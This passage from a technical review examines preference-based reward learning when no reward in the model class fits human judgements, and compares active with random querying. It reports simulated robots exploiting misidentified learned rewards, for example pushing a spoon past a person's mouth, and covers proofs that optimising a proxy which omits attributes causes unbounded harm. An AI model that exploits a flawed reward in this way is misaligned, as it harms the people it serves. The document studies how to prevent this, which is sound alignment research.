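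Simulated robots have made this kind of mistake. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural-network rewards on 52,326 comparisons, which a program answered using a known reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the known one.

| Task | Agreement on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with known reward |
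|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task the learned reward scored the bad behaviour above the good, so the planner didn't cause the failures. In the feeding task, the spoon usually approached from the front in the training data, so the learned reward favoured moving it further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the person's head. Agreeing with more held-out comparisons didn't reliably improve behaviour. With some kinds of noise in the answers, rewards with 99.5 percent agreement produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5 percent.

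The inputs to these rewards included the necessary information. In another test, Tien and colleagues removed the food's position from the reward's inputs, which creates the kind of misfit that a missing feature causes. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell to 4 percent, compared with 97 percent when the inputs included the food's position. This feature was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task, since a robot trained on the known reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food.

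Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when leaving out a feature must end badly. The state of the world, s, has L attributes that a person cares about, and attribute i can't fall below a floor bᵢ. The person's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. A robot maximises a proxy, a continuous function that rises with each of the attributes it includes but omits at least one. Their theorem holds that these two conditions are equivalent:

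- For every number u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u, ignoring the floors, form a closed and bounded set.
- For every u, every such proxy and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that if bₖ is below B, with the other floors fixed, driving the proxy to its highest possible value drives U to u or lower.

(If the proxy keeps approaching its highest value without settling there, U keeps returning to u or lower.) Roughly, the first condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The proof uses the fact that if a state still has some of an omitted attribute to spare, the robot can raise the proxy by giving up a little of that attribute to gain more of an included one.

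For example, let x be how quickly a robot works and y how carefully. Let U = x + y, with the limit eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. The best state is x = y = 0, where U is 0. Let the proxy be x alone.

| Floor on carefulness y | Speed x at the proxy's maximum | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| −5 | 0.69 | −4.31 |
| −10 | 0.69 | −9.31 |

The person's loss grows without limit as the floor falls, while the proxy rises by at most 0.69. If the outcomes in the learner's questions differed a lot in speed but hardly at all in carefulness, a reward based on speed alone would agree with almost every answer. So ν could be close to zero even when maximising the best-in-class reward does unlimited harm.

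The theorem assumes that the robot optimises without restraint and that the omitted attribute can fall very far. If that attribute cannot fall below −1, the loss is modest. A reward that includes everything that matters can still fail if it gives something slightly too much weight. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the learned reward gives a small value to a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. A policy that maximises the average reward stays in that state forever.

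### When a wrong model does little harm

Some results are more encouraging. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study a learner that infers a reward from demonstrations using a wrong model of how people act. In the worst case, a tiny error in that model can cause an enormous error in the reward. Their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. They then prove that, under a smoothness condition,

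average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's,

where θ* is the true reward's parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. The condition is that the log-probability of every action, both in reality and in the model, curves downwards at a rate of at least c as the parameters change. Under it, a better model of people guarantees a tighter limit on the reward's error.

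The experiments were consistent with the bound. They used simulated people who underestimated the role of chance or cared too little about the future, and a policy trained to imitate ten people playing a moon-landing game. The reward error shrank as the model approached the real behaviour, and there was no sign that a small model error could cause a very bad reward.

The theorem assumes that a true reward exists in the class, so it doesn't directly cover a preference learner with no correct reward. We could meet that assumption in the price example by calling 52.5 the true exchange rate and treating the refusals in band 2 as a quirk of behaviour. But the logistic model with β = 1 is nearly flat far from the exchange rate. At a price of 10 the curvature is below 10⁻¹⁸, so c is too, and the bound allows errors far larger than the price scale. The logistic fit is 47.5, so the actual error is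 5 units. The result is a good reason to improve models of human behaviour, but it doesn't show that a small ν keeps the learned reward close to the true one.

A wrong assumption can even be harmless on average. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, consider a robot that is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. For example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap ones, and the robot concludes that they like flashy packaging. If the person would make the same choice from either set of options, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the reverse, then its expected regret compared with a robot that knows the right set is exactly zero, because swapping the two sets turns any loss into an equal gain.

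That is an average over possible mistakes, and a particular mistake can still lead to high regret. The worst case in their simulations was when the person's set and the robot's set each contained options that the other lacked, and the best option was only in the robot's set. The person's choice could then be the worst option in the robot's set, so the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. Average regret was 2.06, against 0.23 or less for the other types of mistake, although the median was zero for all types.

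Freedman and colleagues note that the choice set in a comparison is just the outcomes shown, so a preference learner mostly avoids this problem. Their true reward was also among the robot's candidates. The price example lacks the symmetry that makes the errors cancel, because the missing supplier always pushes the answers in the same direction.

### Limiting the optimisation and asking again

If optimisation turns small misfit into large harm, one response is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that propose this, and quantilization, described earlier, is one way to do it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that keeps every attribute omitted from its reward at its present level, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the example of speed and carefulness, the robot would have to keep y at 0 and could do no harm.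 But the robot needs a way to hold attributes constant even though its reward omits them, which they acknowledge is hard.

Restricting the robot to familiar behaviour is easier to implement but doesn't always help. When Tien and colleagues penalised the robot for straying from the training data, it performed worse because it found ways to exploit the penalty too. In the example with outcomes a, b and c, the restriction causes the problem by confining the model to the two outcomes that the learner rarely compared with each other. Limiting optimisation therefore works best when the reward is accurate near the starting policy, and a designer can only check this by asking about outcomes that this policy produces.

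Another response is to change D as the robot learns. The learner fits a reward, optimises a policy for it, asks the person about outcomes from that policy, and fits again. This addresses the case of 1,000 outcomes, where the planner's first choice is the worst. A few questions about that outcome would expose the error, but only one in 500 random comparisons includes it. Tien and colleagues suggest that repeatedly asking for feedback could help learners tell real causes from coincidences.

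Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this for proxies. At regular intervals, the person gives the robot a new proxy containing the attributes they care about most in the current state. Utility rises at each step if the included attributes matter strictly more than the omitted ones, the robot wastes no resources, and the world changes slowly enough for the person to respond. If the robot can also hold the other attributes constant, a proxy containing only the two attributes that currently matter most and least, updated as these change, eventually leads to the best possible state. This second result requires that utility has diminishing returns and that the person knows how much each attribute currently matters.

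However, new questions don't add rewards to the class, and if the person's judgements are cyclic, the process may never settle. Suppose the person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the learner starts with the ranking A, B, C, so the planner picks A. If the next questions mostly compare A with B and with C, few compare B with C, so the best-fitting ranking gets that pair wrong and becomes C, A, B. The planner then picks C, the next questions are mostly about C, and the ranking becomes B, C, A. The planner picks B, and another round of questions brings back the ranking A, B, C. Each reward is the best in the class for the questions that produced it, but each time the person prefers another outcome to the planner's choice.

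## Experiments with judgements outside the model class

When no reward in the class matches the person's judgements, actively choosing questions has helped in some experiments, made no difference in others and done harm in others. The result depends mainly on how large the misfit is and how the learner picks its questions. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated people, because researchers can place a simulated person's true reward outside the class.

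### Simulated moral judgements

Keswani and colleagues ran an early, direct test of this in 2024. Their simulated people compare pairs of cases, such as two patients who need a kidney, and each case has 3 to 15 features. The learner makes 5 to 50 queries and always fits a linear reward. Its score is the share of 1,000 held-out comparisons that the reward predicts correctly, averaged over 50 simulated people in each setting.

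Keswani and colleagues compared random questions with two active methods, each of which draws 1,000 random pairs at every step and asks about one of them. One method fits a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the two kinds of answer, and asks about the pair nearest the boundary. They call this a version-space method, but it is closer to Dasgupta's learner that always queries the point nearest its threshold than to strict elimination, because it never discards a reward and later answers can outweigh earlier ones. The other method picks the question with the highest information gain under a Bayesian model. A support vector machine produces the final reward in all cases, so the methods differ only in the answers they collect.

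Both active methods beat random questions in every setting of the control runs, where the linear class was right and the answers were steady. Active questions can fail for reasons unrelated to misfit. Tifrea, Clarysse and Yang proved in 2023 that, for logistic regression with many features, asking about the points nearest the boundary can do worse than asking at random. This can happen even when the data are noiseless, the class is correct and the learner picks its questions using the ideal boundary. Since the active methods did better than random questions in the control runs, misfit is the more likely cause of the losses in the other runs.

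| What the linear reward can't express | Active questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| The person uses a shallow decision tree | With many features, information gain was slightly better after 30 questions. With few features, both active methods were often no better or worse. |
| The importance of one feature depends on another | Both active methods could be better after 30 questions if such interactions were far fewer than the features. Accuracy fell as interactions increased. |
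| The person uses features hidden from the learner | As more features were hidden, accuracy fell and the methods' results moved closer together. |

The last two rows fit the theory of agnostic learning, in which the saving from active questions shrinks as the misfit rate ν grows. To estimate ν for the hidden features, suppose the person gives ten independent features about equal weight. If one is hidden from the learner, the best linear reward on the other nine disagrees with the person on about 10 percent of comparisons. With three hidden, it disagrees on about 18 percent. Both rates are much higher than the 2.5 percent in the exchange-rate example.

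A hidden feature that is independent of the others acts like random noise, so it raises ν but doesn't change the best weights on the visible features. The distrusted supplier in the price example does more damage because its offers are all in band 2, which moves the best exchange rate from 52.5 to 45. If the simulated features are independent, as the set-up suggests, the hidden-feature test doesn't cover this kind of misfit.

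The decision-tree results may partly reflect how the simulation handles ties. A tree with four leaves gives the same score to at least a quarter of random pairs. Under the paper's response rule, the simulated person then always picks whichever case appears second. Any reward gets half of these ties wrong, so ties alone make ν at least 12.5 percent. If the code follows that rule, some of the poor accuracy comes from the order of the cases rather than from a preference that a linear reward can't express.

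### People who change their minds

No fixed reward fits a person whose preferences change during questioning. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who switched to a different linear reward after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some kept only the feature that had mattered most to them, some began to use more features, and some switched to entirely new weights.

With five features, information gain recovered well. It overtook random questions within 10 further questions on average after an early switch to a single feature, and within 20 even after a switch to new weights. With ten features and a later switch, both active methods often did no better than random questions, or worse, for the rest of the run. The learner had used its early questions to estimate weights that no longer applied, and it kept choosing questions partly based on those old answers. A designer could discard the early answers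 or give them less weight, but would need to know roughly when the person's preferences settle.

They also compared two kinds of random variation. In one, noise with standard deviation σ is added to the difference between the two cases' scores. Information gain beat random questions even at high σ, while the boundary method lost its advantage as σ grew. A likely reason is that the boundary method favours pairs of almost identical cases, where noise easily flips the answer, while information gain avoids them.

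In the other kind, the person's weights vary from one question to the next, and active questions had almost no advantage at any σ. But the same σ produces different amounts of noise in the two tests. If the features are spread evenly over their range of 1 to 10, varying the weights changes the score difference of a typical random pair about four times as much as adding noise directly. So part of the contrast may come from the amount of noise rather than its source.

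### What kidney-allocation studies found

Some of these simulations are based on a 2024 study by Boestler and colleagues, which Keswani and colleagues summarise. Participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. They attended ten daily sessions of 60 comparisons each, six of which appeared in every session.

On some repeated comparisons, participants went against their own majority choice 10 to 18 percent of the time. Any fixed reward must disagree with their choices at least that often on those comparisons. Participants' choices seemed to vary more when they found the comparison difficult. This is a problem for active learners, which tend to select comparisons between closely matched options.

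For many participants, the weights that best explained their choices also varied significantly between sessions, so some of the variation on repeated questions may come from changing preferences rather than slips. A designer can reduce the effect of slips by asking a question several times and taking the majority answer, but this does not help when a preference is still changing.

There is also evidence that people's moral judgements don't follow a weighted sum. In 2016, Cohen and Ahn compared linear and non-linear models of answers to moral dilemmas and found that exponential models often fitted best. Neither study compared active with random questions, so although they show that misfit can occur with human judgements, they don't show how it would affect an active learner.

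### Where informative questions lose to random ones

The clearest case of harm comes from predicting numbers rather than comparisons. Tang and colleagues tested a Bayesian learner that fits a straight line to data from the curve

y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x²,

plus a little noise. The learner chose ten values of x between −4 and 4, and the test values were spread evenly over the same range. In a harder version they added 0.2x³ to the curve. They ran each test 20 times.

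An ideal version of this learner measures only at the two ends of the range, because those points are the most informative for fitting a straight line under constant noise. The curve is at −15 when x is −4 and at 1 when x is 4, so the learner settles on y = −7 + 2x. The best line for the whole range is y = −1.67 + 2x, so the learned line has the right slope but is more than 5 units too low.

| True curve | Average squared error of the best line | Average squared error of a line fitted at the two ends |
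|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 5.7 | 34.1 |
| With the cubic term | 9.4 | 46.6 |

With the quadratic curve, ten random questions would typically give an error of about 7 or 8. More questions at the ends wouldn't help, since the learner's estimate of the curve's height there is already almost exact. If the true curve were a straight line, the ends would be excellent places to ask.

The experimental results match this calculation. When the model was correct, plain Bayesian questioning and random questioning ended with similar errors. With either curve, plain Bayesian questioning did worse than random questioning on average, and its results varied widely.

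The question rule that Tang and colleagues propose multiplies the information gain by

1 − λ · (mismatch after the question / mismatch before it),

where the mismatch measures how far the questions so far are from the distribution of test inputs. Their full method has another factor that favours questions likely to offset the misfit. With suitable settings it had the lowest error of the methods they compared on the quadratic curve, and also in two other tests, locating sound sources and predicting drug levels in blood.

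At λ = 0.25, however, it did worse than random questions on the cubic curve. Such a low weight has little effect because a question that leaves the mismatch unchanged keeps 75 percent of its information score, while one that removes the mismatch entirely keeps 100 percent. Being representative can therefore raise a question's score by at most a third, and the method still picks a question at the end of the range if it is much more informative. At λ = 1, a question that leaves the mismatch unchanged scores zero.

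A high λ isn't always better. The full method also did worse than random questions at λ = 0.25 in the drug test, but in the sound test it did worse at λ = 1. Tang and colleagues leave the choice of settings to future work. This is a serious gap, because a designer who doesn't know how the model is wrong has no obvious way to choose them.

Their explanation of the gain on the polynomial curves also needs correcting. They credit part of it to questions that make the learner's error offset the misfit, but when the class contains only straight lines, the term for this effect in their error formula is always zero. The best line's errors have no linear trend, or another line would fit better. The gap between two lines is itself a line, so its product with those errors averages to zero. Any gain from the full method here therefore came from getting closer to the best line.

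This result doesn't carry over directly to preference learning, because a learner that asks for comparisons looks for cases where the person is nearly indifferent rather than for the ends of a range. In the exchange-rate example, such questions do at least as well as random ones in the long run. In preference learning too, though, a question can be very informative about the parameters of a wrong model and still make its predictions worse.

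### Reward-learning experiments from 2026

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) comes closer to the problem by learning linear rewards for pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway traffic. Most of the true rewards in these tasks are non-linear. One pandemic reward, for example, includes a penalty proportional to the strictness of the lockdown raised to the power 1.5. Language models write a small set of features. The learner then generates hypothetical outcomes by choosing values for those features, queries preferences between the pairs it is most uncertain about, and fits a linear reward.

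They measured how well the learned reward ranked real outcomes, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match. If there are no ties, we can convert it into a rate of disagreement on pairs. These are the results after 2,000 noisy answers:

| True reward | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, first | 0.73 | 13.5% |
| Pandemic, second | 0.94 | 3% |
| Insulin, first | 0.74 | 13% |
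| Insulin, second | 0.71 | 14.5% |

A linear reward can evidently do quite well here, but how well depends heavily on the features. When the learner used the raw measurements for the insulin task instead, the correlations fell to 0.44 and 0.07. Good features can also remove the misfit completely, because a weighted sum can match a non-linear reward if one feature already contains the non-linear part.

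These results don't show how the learner handles contradictory answers. The true reward can't score invented outcomes, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a stand-in reward to the true ranking of real outcomes and used it to answer the questions. They don't state its form. If the stand-in is linear, a reward in the class can reproduce its preferences, and the remaining errors come from the stand-in or the small number of answers.

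Their study also doesn't show how much the choice of questions contributed. Its method needed far fewer answers than one method that learned from random pairs of real outcomes, and matched or beat another. But those methods also used neural networks and different features.

One version of the method assumes noiseless answers and is very close to strict elimination. It keeps all the weights that satisfy every answer so far and prioritises pairs on which those weights disagree. As argued earlier for CAL, answers to such questions can't empty the set of weights, apart from the effects of small numerical tolerances. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest this version for answers from a language model. When a language model answered from a detailed description of the true reward, the rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.97 across the six rewards. At 0.20, the learned reward ranks about 40 percent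 of pairs wrongly. The language model may have misunderstood the goal, or no linear reward may have fitted it. Agreement with the collected answers can't distinguish these explanations, since the method is designed to fit every answer in either case.

Zhou and Biyik isolated the effect of question choice better, though they didn't set out to test misfit. They trained neural-network rewards on 12 simulated control tasks. After 8 initial answers, they asked 60 more questions, chosen either actively or at random. A program answered using a known reward and made mistakes on roughly 5 to 15 percent of pairs. When active questions were chosen by information gain, they led to significantly faster learning than random ones for three of the five ways of representing uncertainty. For Zhou and Biyik's own method the improvement was small and not significant (p = 0.077), and for the fifth there was none.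 When they switched to other common rules for choosing questions, the active versions of the two best methods no longer beat their random versions. So if an experiment finds no benefit from active questions, misfit isn't necessarily the reason.

Zhou and Biyik also tested the five methods on answers from crowds of real people, and none predicted them well. They attribute this to differences between the people, which a method designed for one person's preferences can't represent. This is probably the most realistic misfit in these experiments.

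Most other robot studies use a true reward that the learner can represent. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the simulated person's reward is linear, like the learner's, and the tests of Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting used random errors. The user study by Bobu and colleagues tested a missing feature with real people, but the participants corrected a moving robot instead of answering questions that it chose.

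Melikidze and colleagues, mentioned at the start, found a large saving in data for language models. A perfect fit is unlikely for judgements about free text, so this suggests that active questions can save data despite some misfit. But the result doesn't measure ν or show how close the learned reward came to the best in its class. A large saving is compatible with either a small misfit or a learner that stopped short of the best reward.

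### Predictions still to be tested

Several of the outcomes that the theory predicts have appeared in these experiments, but usually in a simpler problem than learning a person's reward.

| Prediction | Evidence in these experiments |
|---|---|
| Active questions save less as misfit grows | Observed with simulated people by Keswani and colleagues |
| Informative questions can do worse than random ones | Observed in regression by Tang and colleagues, and in some settings by Keswani and colleagues |
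| The first few answers decide where the learner ends up | Observed with classifiers by Mussmann and Liang, but not tested with rewards |
| Strict elimination ends with a reward that fits every answer and is wrong elsewhere | Proved, but not tested with people |
| Agnostic methods approach the best reward in the class | Supported by small experiments with classifiers, but not tested with human comparisons |
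| The learner's beliefs never settle | Not tested |

Averaging results over runs, as is usual, could hide the third of these. In the exchange-rate example, suppose half the runs of an active Bayesian learner end at 45 and half at 52.5. Their average disagreement is 3.75 percent, compared with 5 percent for random questions. The active learner looks better even though half of its runs are stuck at a reward with twice the minimum disagreement. To detect this, researchers would have to repeat runs for the same person with different opening questions and report each run separately. Runs of 50 questions may also be too short, since errors from having few answers can hide the difference between two limits.

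Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which people answer both active and random questions, and expect these to be expensive. The cost depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. They would need about 900 random test questions per method to distinguish 5 percent disagreement from 2.5 percent with the usual 95 percent confidence and 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if errors on the same person's answers tend to be correlated. Each participant in the kidney-allocation study answered 600 questions over ten days, so a test of this size is feasible with a modest number of people.
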